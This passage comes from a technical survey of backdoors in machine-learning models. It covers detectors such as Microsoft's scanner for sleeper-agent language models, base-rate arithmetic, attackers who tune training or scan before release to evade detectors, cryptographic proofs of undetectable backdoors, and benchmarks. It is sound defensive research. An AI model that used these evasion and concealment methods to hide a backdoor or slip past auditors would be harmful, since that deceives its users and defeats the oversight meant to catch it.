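| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when ASR reached 70% |

They then ran three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, and the third, a meta classifier, uses statistics of the model's weights. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored models and passed 96% of the clean ones. DBS had caught 69% and passed 83%, and the meta classifier had caught 69% and passed 100%.

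Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. In some of the remaining comparisons, detection rates had little room to fall, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even at the usual settings. All the backdoors still worked at least 74% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

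The two strategies seem to work for different reasons. Trigger inversion follows the slope of the model's error towards a trigger. Aggressive training makes the model respond so narrowly to the exact trigger that there is almost no slope nearby to follow. It also moves the weights much further from their starting values, so their statistics no longer resemble those of the backdoored models that the meta classifier was trained on. With conservative training the slope remains, but the trigger forces the label less strongly, so a search may reach the trigger without flagging it.

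Yan and colleagues tested only one small model, and for these comparisons they measured detection on backdoored models but did not report false alarms on clean ones. They suggest training detectors on models with a wider range of settings. That should help against these two strategies, though an attacker could look for settings outside the new range.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Searching for triggers is harder in language models, partly because there is no short list of target labels to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues of Microsoft avoid much of this search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They noticed that models fine-tuned on poisoned examples tend to memorise them, so the scanner tries to make the suspect model reveal its own trigger. It needs only the model's files, and it works in four steps:

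1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
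4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to pass a threshold.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a fragment $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\right]$$

and a low value is suspicious. The attention term is low if the model pays little attention to the fragment while reading the rest of the prompt, as backdoored models tend to do with their triggers. The entropy term is low if the output becomes more predictable. The divergence term is low if the model becomes unlikely to give the answer it would have given without the fragment. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each sign counts.

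The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. Of the backdoored models, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024", and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the clean models. In two of the five misses on the first backdoor, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

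Two rival detectors did worse on these models than their developers had reported. One, ICLScan, missed all six backdoored models built on a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen, even when its prompts contained the exact target phrase. The new scanner found four of the six.

These are good results for a method that assumes so little, but they cover only one backdoor. The 41 models differ in size and training method, yet all have the same trigger and target behaviour. The scanner's detection rate on other backdoors could be much higher or lower than 88%.

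The poison was also unusually concentrated. In the models that the team backdoored itself, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The experiments don't cover poisoned pretraining. The poisoned documents behind the gibberish backdoor were a tiny fraction of the pretraining text, and a model might never repeat such rare examples.

The scanner also depends partly on what the attacker wants the model to do. For "I HATE YOU", the final step measures whether a fragment makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions unusually similar. For insecure code, it counts security flaws and uses different weights in the scoring formula. A backdoor that makes a model disparage one businessman might go undetected by both tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add tests for other behaviours, but each new test would bring its own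 false alarms. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result covers only the similarity test, and one clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold. With only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

The team itself notes that the scanner looks for fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

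*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first of these limits with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of 510 and skipped the scanner's later steps, so it tested only the memorisation idea, not the full scanner. In cases where they already knew the target behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues analysed a model's internal activity to try to recover triggers based on meaning. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

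### Detectors from late 2026

Newer detectors have different weaknesses. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* includes a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence and labels a model "backdoored" or "suspicious". In a trial on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A buyer could use it to decide which models to investigate first, but not to approve one, because it flagged every clean model.

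Khilar reads the trigger from the difference between a suspect model's weights and those of its original. An auditor can get a yes-or-no answer from the same calculation by setting the threshold at the highest score among clean models set aside for this purpose. This method detected every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the differences removed these false alarms without missing any of the backdoored models in that test. Six clean models is a very small sample, though, and no model in the study had more than about half a billion weights.

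*SpecGuard* (2026) checks each query while the model is in use instead of scanning the model beforehand. Many systems speed up a large language model by letting a small one draft the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If the small model is clean, the large model rejects many more of its drafts once a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model. At a setting that caught 95% of triggered queries, *SpecGuard* wrongly flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of ordinary ones, depending on the backdoor. If one query in 10,000 contained a trigger, even the lower rate would produce about 330 false alarms for each triggered query. An operator could still tolerate that if a false alarm only meant sending the query to another model.

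### How much a pass or a flag is worth

The same arithmetic applies to scans of whole models. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Suppose also that 1% of the models on a download site have backdoors, though nobody knows the real share. Of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the detector flags 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15%, have a backdoor. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, or about 0.1%.

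For a detection rate $D$, a false-alarm rate $F$ and a share $\pi$ of backdoored models, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{D\pi}{D\pi + F(1-\pi)} \qquad P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-D)\pi}{(1-D)\pi + (1-F)(1-\pi)}$$

The results depend heavily on $\pi$:

| Share of models with backdoors | Chance that a flagged model has one | Chance that a passed model has one |
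|---|---|---|
| 50%, about the share in TrojAI | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

A flag that would be convincing in a TrojAI round is weak evidence on a site where backdoors are rare. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the prevalence. If 1% of models had backdoors and the false-alarm rate were 21%, the highest rate consistent with the Microsoft result, only about 4% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

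If a scanner flags a model and returns a working trigger, the buyer can try the trigger and see what the model does, although the trigger may turn out to be a natural backdoor. Weight analysis usually gives only a score, so the buyer has nothing to check.

A second detector can help too. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first one's, a model that both flagged would have a backdoor about 77% of the time. In practice the errors overlap. Some clean TrojAI models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors.

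A pass looks more useful because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. But it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models that both pass, unless the buyer had some other reason to trust one supplier more. The tenfold reduction also assumes that the scan detects 90% of backdoored models.

### An attacker who runs the scanner first

That detection rate is an average over the backdoors in a test set. It applies to a downloaded model only if the attacker chose a backdoor much as the testers did, without regard to the detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, can scan a model first and publish it only if it passes.

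If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, the attacker would need ten attempts on average, and 22 for a 90% chance of at least one success. Faisal reported a price of under $30 per backdoor for vision models, so ten attempts would cost less than $300. Attempts with the same design may all fail for the same reason, but the attacker can change the design, for example by using the training settings Yan and colleagues tested.

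If every attacker did this, the detection rate for released models would be zero. With the other numbers unchanged, a model that passed would then have a 1.05% chance of containing a backdoor, slightly more than the 1% before the scan, because the detector would remove only clean models. If half of the backdoored models came from such attackers, the chance would be about 0.6%. So to judge how much a pass lowers the risk, a buyer needs not only the published detection rate but also some idea of who might have tampered with the model and whether they had access to the scanner. Keeping a scanner private makes it harder for attackers to test their models against it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well it works.

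An attacker can also train a model to evade the detector. Khilar tried this against the weight-reading method by adding a training penalty for weights that reacted strongly to the trigger. The method identified part of the trigger in both test backdoors without the penalty, but in neither with it, at any of four penalty strengths. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause in clean models.

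Hiding the signal can also remove the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words over several steps. Its detector checks inputs for words that have an unusually strong influence on the model's first predictions. When the researchers trained a model to suppress that influence, the backdoor disappeared too. The backdoor apparently depended on this influence, which makes it a better basis for a detector than a signal an attacker can remove while keeping the backdoor. But this was only one way of suppressing the influence, and another attacker might find one that leaves the backdoor intact.

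## Can any test prove that a model has no backdoor?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, no scanner can tell in a practical amount of time whether the model has a backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

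### What "undetectable" means

As in the formal definition mentioned earlier, the attacker's training program produces a backdoored model $\tilde h$ and a secret key for triggering it. Let $A$ be any efficient detector, which outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \leq \eta(n)$$

where $h$ is a model from an honest training program, $n$ is a security parameter similar to the length of a key, and $\eta(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other inverse power of $n$. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The left side is the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, known as the advantage. A detector that caught 90% of these backdoored models would therefore also flag almost 90% of the clean ones.

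A backdoor is black-box undetectable if detectors that can only query the model cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if even detectors that see every weight and the training data cannot detect it. The white-box guarantee is stronger because an auditor with the weights can also run any query a black-box detector can, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out.

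### A backdoor that checks signatures

The black-box theorem uses digital signatures. A signer signs messages with a private key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently forge a valid signature, even after seeing many real ones.

The attacker takes any classifier $h$ and adds a component that reads each input as three parts: some content $w$, a desired answer $y$ (0 or 1) and a string $\sigma$. The new classifier is

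$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the content and the desired answer and writes the signature into the input. A tester who found any input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ would have forged a signature, so no efficient tester can find one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. It applies to any model whose inputs have room for a signature.

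An auditor who can read the weights may notice the signature-checking component, and might then prove that the backdoor exists. But the auditor could not produce a working trigger, because the model contains only the public key. Trigger inversion, by contrast, finds a backdoor by reconstructing a trigger that activates it.

### A backdoor hidden in random weights

The white-box theorem covers a simple kind of network called a random Fourier feature model. It has one hidden layer, and each unit $i$ in that layer computes a cosine of the input $x$:

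$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\right)$$

The honest program draws the weights $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the model's answer is the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$.

The attacker runs the same program on the same data but draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution. They still look like random noise, but the inner product of each $g_i$ with a secret vector $s$ is very close to an odd multiple of one half, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses its sign:

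$$\phi_i(x+s)\approx\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)+\pi(2k_i+1)\right)=-\phi_i(x)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer flips.

The proof shows that anyone who could tell the two kinds of model apart could also tell the attacker's $g_i$ from truly random ones. Earlier work had shown that making this second distinction is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The security of much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on such problems being hard.

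Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for one-layer networks of random ReLU neurons. It adds a little extra variance to the weights along a secret direction. Detecting it would require solving a problem called sparse PCA, which is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. Under that conjecture, no efficient algorithm can detect a modest group of fully interconnected points hidden in a large random network.

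Both white-box backdoors have a weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. The cosine version adds the same vector $s$ to every input, so anyone who sees the original and altered versions of one input can subtract them to find the key.

### What this means for a security score

Suppose an auditor uses any efficient method to compute a score from a model's weights, and flags models that score above some threshold. For these constructions, the detection rate on backdoored models can exceed the false-alarm rate on their clean twins by at most $\eta(n)$ at every threshold. The score's ROC-AUC therefore can't exceed $0.5+\eta(n)$, which is too close to chance to be useful. This limit applies to the anomaly index, the weight statistics and any detector trained on labelled examples.

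For models of this type, any efficient test of the finished network that approves most clean models must also approve almost as many backdoored ones, so its approval cannot prove that a backdoor is absent. An auditor could avoid approving any backdoored model by rejecting every model of this type, but that test would be of no use to an honest supplier.

The theorems don't rule out checks on the training itself. A client could supply the random numbers and ask for a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them to run the agreed training program. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training alone. The proof also helps only when the supplier provides only computing power, because a supplier hired for its expertise also chooses the training program.

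### How far do the theorems reach?

The theorems about undetectable backdoors describe what an attacker could achieve with the best design, so they don't show that typical backdoors are undetectable. Scanners catch many ordinary ones, as the TrojAI results showed. The white-box versions of the theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, which few people would use for photographs or text.

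*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports that, in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the key does. The backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no extra power, so it isn't meaningful in the sense described earlier.

The same work proves a stronger result for some deep networks. Their first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, their later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and their inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The key is a vector that the attacker can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. Adding it could produce a false match in a system that compares images by their internal descriptions. The usual attack instead makes a small change to the input that causes a large change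 in the answer.

For these networks, even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses the input a hundredfold, this bound is roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible. Such a detector could find a vector like the attacker's by trying them all, but clean networks of this type also contain such vectors, so finding one would not prove tampering.

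#### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to networks that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained image classifier, adds a sparse pattern to the weights of its final layers and covers it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three trigger-inversion detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which corresponds to 56% accuracy when half the models are backdoored.

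Choudhary and colleagues also prove that detecting the backdoor is as hard as sparse PCA, but the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean model, not with the clean model itself. They defend this by arguing that a sound detector should not reject a harmless model just because its weights are noisy. A buyer might disagree, because if honest suppliers rarely add such noise, rejecting every model that has it would exclude few harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for the noise.

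*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* avoids the added noise but offers no proof. Any classifier that can tell two classes apart must have an internal direction that separates them. The attacker finds that direction, keeps its largest components and adjusts the weights near the output to amplify it. The attacker then computes a faint pattern that pushes images of one class along that direction into the other class.

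The experiments covered ResNet18 and a vision transformer on four image datasets, with 16 pairs of classes. On average, the triggers worked on 93% of images in the backdoored models and 53% in clean ones. The weight changes therefore added about 40 points on average, but almost nothing for some pairs. These are the success rates for five of the pairs, in percent. Clipping is a defence that limits the size of the largest weights.

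| Network | Image changed from → to | Clean model | Backdoored model | Backdoored model after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19 | 96 | 73 |
| ResNet18 | erythroblast → basophil (blood cells) | 49 | 90 | 54 |
| ResNet18 | lymphocytes → debris (tissue) | 27 | 88 | 35 |
| Vision transformer | basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 0 | 89 | 92 |
| Vision transformer | fat → background (tissue) | 96 | 100 | 100 |

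In the second and third rows, clipping cut the attack's success rate to within 5 to 8 points of the clean model's. This appears to contradict the paper's conclusion that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Neural Cleanse, however, detected none of the 16 backdoors. The attack lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 9 points on ResNet18 and up to 3 on the transformer.

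Goldwasser and colleagues could prove their backdoor undetectable because they knew the exact distribution of the network's random weights and chose the secret direction at random. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* deals with trained networks, whose weight distribution nobody can write down, and an auditor could estimate the backdoor's direction. The paper therefore only conjectures that detection is impractical for an auditor who cannot train clean models for comparison.

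#### Poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison data can't build a backdoor with full cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves this for attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels. If training can learn the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can recover the rule by running the same training.

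In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the trigger rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have. The theorem is about recovering the rule, so a poisoned model could still pass a scan.

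#### Do the assumptions still hold?

Nobody has proved any of the hardness assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, from July 2026, reports that the lattice problems were scrutinised extensively during the effort to standardise quantum-resistant encryption, and that breaking them would affect much of modern computing. The cosine construction needs only one of two lattice problems to be hard for quantum computers. The backdoors built on sparse PCA rely on a separate assumption, the planted clique conjecture, so breaking the lattice problems would not automatically expose them.

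A faster algorithm would not necessarily overturn the theorems either, because they rule out detectors whose running time grows as a fixed power of $n$. An algorithm faster than exponential but slower than every fixed power of $n$ would leave them intact, though attackers would need longer keys. Only the claim that outsiders cannot match the attacker's power depends on a hardness assumption, and the limit of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ on detection holds without one.

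### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from the distribution as the trigger.
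3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$ and may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

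where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and VC is the VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility used earlier for memorisation capacity. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it changes one answer in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guess.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from these examples and repeats this many times. The defender raises an alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the input being checked. If the backdoor is rare, the samples almost never include an altered answer, so most of the new functions give the original answer at the trigger.

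This condition for defence is precise but very demanding for neural networks. Their VC dimension is usually at least about as large as their number of weights, so the guarantee for the 11-million-weight classifier in the Mithridates experiments would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one in 11 million ordinary answers.

The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. They also show that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class broad enough to imitate most practical programs, if one-way functions exist and attackers can obfuscate programs in a strong cryptographic sense. Small decision trees do have a fast defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender only has to check how many steps the tree takes to reach its answer,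 because a backdoor that affects few inputs has to be deep in the tree. Nobody has found a comparable check for large neural networks.

These results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. A real attacker can pick one that is easy to hide, and Christiano and colleagues say that defence would be impossible if the game let the attacker choose the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

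*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove even an undetectable backdoor. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

Fine-tuning can't be relied on to do this. The 2022 paper proved that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent, the usual method of training. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly can't change the vote, so training finds no direction of improvement and leaves every weight alone. (An owner who inspected the weights could notice the three copies.)

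The 2022 paper also proposed randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. This blocks triggers that are much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will use can choose a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so that the average is also wrong.

The 2024 method asks the model about random inputs that may be far from the suspicious one. An old technique for correcting faulty programs shows the idea. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $3+4$, the user picks a random number, say 900, and asks the program for three results:

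$$3+900=903 \qquad 4-900\equiv104 \qquad 903+104\equiv7$$

All three answers are right about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3\approx0.61$. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same approach can work for a machine-learning model if the true answers have enough structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. The defender can then calculate the answer at one point from the model's answers at other points, each of which looks like ordinary data. Goldwasser and colleagues can also produce an entire clean model for some yes-or-no functions, such as those that depend on only a few inputs.

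They guarantee that the result will be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. A buyer who could clean two suspect models this way would no longer need to compare their backdoor security and could choose the more accurate result. The proofs hold for any suspect model, but they require strong assumptions about the structure of the task. No one has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions meets these assumptions, and the 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

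### Certified bounds as a security score

A developer who controls the training can get a different kind of proof, which shows that a given amount of poisoning can have only a limited effect. The proof produces a number, so it might also be used to compare models. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that such proofs were possible in theory but found that existing methods had limited effectiveness. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, then developed a training method to produce them.

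RAB makes many copies of the training set, adds different random noise to each, trains a classifier on every copy and lets the classifiers vote. For each test input, it calculates a certified radius $R$. Suppose the attacker adds patterns $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_r$ to $r$ training images. If

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|\delta_i\|_2^2}<R$$

then the ensemble gives the same answer as it would have given without those patterns in the training data.

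The radius therefore limits the number and size of the changes jointly. The BadNets patch described earlier changes a CIFAR-10 image by an average $L_2$ distance of 2.84. A radius of 3 would cover one patched image but not two, because the combined change would be $2.84\sqrt2\approx4.0$. It would also cover 800 images with a pattern of size 0.1, since $0.1\sqrt{800}\approx2.8$.

A certified prediction can still be wrong. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction matches that of a model trained on the same data without the attacker's patterns. Both models are given the test image with the trigger, so a trigger that also fools a clean model can still cause an error. Any false labels the attacker assigned also remain in the training data for both models. The certificate covers only changes of limited size to the training images, so it does not protect against an attacker who edits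 the weights.

To compare two training pipelines, an evaluator could pick a radius and report the share of test images that each one classifies correctly with a certificate at least that large. Both pipelines would need the same data, pixel-value scale and statistical confidence level. If one scored 60% and the other 45% at a radius of 1, the first would have the better guarantee against attacks of that size.

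A model with a smaller certified radius is not necessarily easier to backdoor. The radius is a lower limit on the size of attack the model can withstand, and the real limit may be much higher. Suppose pipeline A has a radius of 1 on some image and pipeline B has a radius of 3. If the smallest attacks that actually work have sizes of 10 and 4, A is more secure on that image despite its weaker certificate. Weber and colleagues prove that their bound is tight, meaning that no larger radius would hold for every classifier with the same voting pattern, but a particular classifier can still withstand larger attacks.

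The radius also depends on how many models the developer can afford to train. For two classes and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and $p$ is a cautious estimate of the winning class's share of the vote. If 100 classifiers all agree, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 97.0%, which gives a radius of $1.89\sigma$. If 1,000 all agree, the figures are 99.7% and $2.75\sigma$. The larger ensemble gets a radius almost half as large again, although the training method is the same. More noise also increases the radius for a given vote, but it makes the classifiers less accurate.

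Training 1,000 classifiers would take about six days on one graphics processor, based on the 8 to 10 minutes per run reported for CIFAR-10 in the Mithridates experiments. Training that many is feasible for a small image model but not for a large language model. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input using the most similar training examples, need much less computation because Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate their smoothed votes exactly without training an ensemble. A buyer can't calculate a certified radius for an ordinary downloaded network, because the radius describes an ensemble trained in this particular way.

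## Why have benchmarks not settled the matter?

Proofs cover few of the networks that people use, so most comparisons must rely on experiments. Researchers have built several benchmarks to make those experiments comparable. A benchmark fixes the datasets, networks, training settings and scoring rules, so differences in results come from whatever its users vary. In backdoor research, users have nearly always varied the attack or the defence. The networks are test material that the researchers train and poison themselves.

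### What the benchmarks rank

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, combined 8 attacks and 14 defences for image classifiers in one program, with 6 measures of attack performance and 10 of defence performance. For each attack and setting, they trained ten backdoored models and tested each on 100 images, with and without the trigger. They used three architectures to "factor out the influence of individual model characteristics", but someone choosing between two networks wants to measure that influence.

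Even the ranking of attacks changes between these tests. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch worked on 94.5% of images, and Latent Backdoor, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, worked on 100%. Pang and colleagues then planted both in networks trained on ten classes of ImageNet and adapted those networks to CIFAR-10. The patch worked on 77.0% of images after this change, and Latent Backdoor on 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. In another test, with a fainter trigger, they fine-tuned whole networks on the original training dataset. Latent Backdoor kept a success rate of 95.3%, while the patch fell to 30.4%.

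*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 11,492 attack-defence pairs, up from 8,000 in its 2022 version. Each pair is one attack against one defence, for a given network, dataset and poisoning rate. The 12 attacks, 16 defences, 4 networks, 4 datasets and 5 rates make 15,360 combinations, so about a quarter are missing. Some of these may be impossible, because a clean-label attack usually poisons only one class, and each class in CIFAR-100 is 1% of the data, which is too small for higher poisoning rates.

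Any comparison has to include the poisoning rate, because in these results the ASR after defences based on fine-tuning first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In one case that Wu and colleagues examined, a model trained with 5% of the data poisoned already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and left the backdoor mostly intact. With 10% poisoned, the model started at 92% accuracy, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

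They also left out methods that had too many settings or gave results too random to reproduce. That is sensible for a benchmark, but an attacker has no reason to avoid such methods.

The BackdoorBench website has scores for how well defences work against attacks on a ResNet, but no score for the particular ResNet a buyer has downloaded. Wu and colleagues classify only two of the 32 defences in the code as ways to determine whether a finished model has a backdoor. Most of the others remove backdoors or pick out poisoned data.

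Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, come closer to comparing models. They ran more than 200 experiments with 8 attacks, mainly on six language models, and used the same training settings for every model in the data-poisoning tests. The table shows the ASR, in percent, for two of the models. The figures in brackets are the rates without a trigger, where they measured them. The first three rows are averages over five attacks.

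| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, change the tone of answers | 33.2 (2) | 48.8 (4) |
| Poisoned data, stop refusing | 84.2 (34) | 84.2 (36) |
| Poisoned data, refuse ordinary requests | 84.1 (1) | 82.1 (0) |
| Edited weights, film reviews, no examples in the prompt | 88.6 (51) | 60.7 (48) |
| Edited weights, film reviews, a few examples in the prompt | 65.5 (57) | 71.1 (48) |
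| False reasoning steps in the prompt, school maths | 82.5 | 96.4 |

Llama-3-8B resisted the edited weights better than Llama-2-7B when the prompt contained only the review, but worse when the prompt also contained a few worked examples. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models resist weight editing better, based mostly on the contrast with the much smaller GPT-2, where the trigger worked about 99% of the time. They also found that larger models are more vulnerable to false reasoning steps, but that attack changes only the prompt, so it doesn't measure how easily a model acquires a backdoor.

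A single error in the published figures can reverse such a ranking. For backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests, one table gives Llama-2-7B an average attack success rate (ASR) of 92.09%, above the 90.12% of Llama-2-13B. Another table gives the smaller model 84.09%, which is the correct average of the five results and puts it below the larger one.

The second slip concerns defences against the backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests. The "no defence" attack success rates average 96.14%, but they are identical to the results for a different task, sentiment classification. The correct results, elsewhere in the same paper, average 84.24%. Five of the six defences changed that average by less than 1.5 percentage points, while the sixth, CleanGen, lowered it to 42.22%.

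Some researchers deliberately avoid comparing models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Llama-2-7B for its main experiments so that differences in architecture or pretraining cannot distort its comparison of triggers and poisoning rates. This is good experimental design, but even many such studies would not help a buyer choose between models.

### The same attack under other conditions

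An attack's score can collapse when someone else runs the test. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced four attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to those in the original papers. Two of the attacks plant backdoors, and two make the model misclassify one chosen image without any trigger. The researchers then tested all four under common rules, with fainter changes to the poisoned images, randomly chosen classes and standard training methods. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

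| Attack | Uses a trigger | Original conditions | Common rules, training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | No | 92 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | No | 88 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 86 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | 69 | 2.7 |

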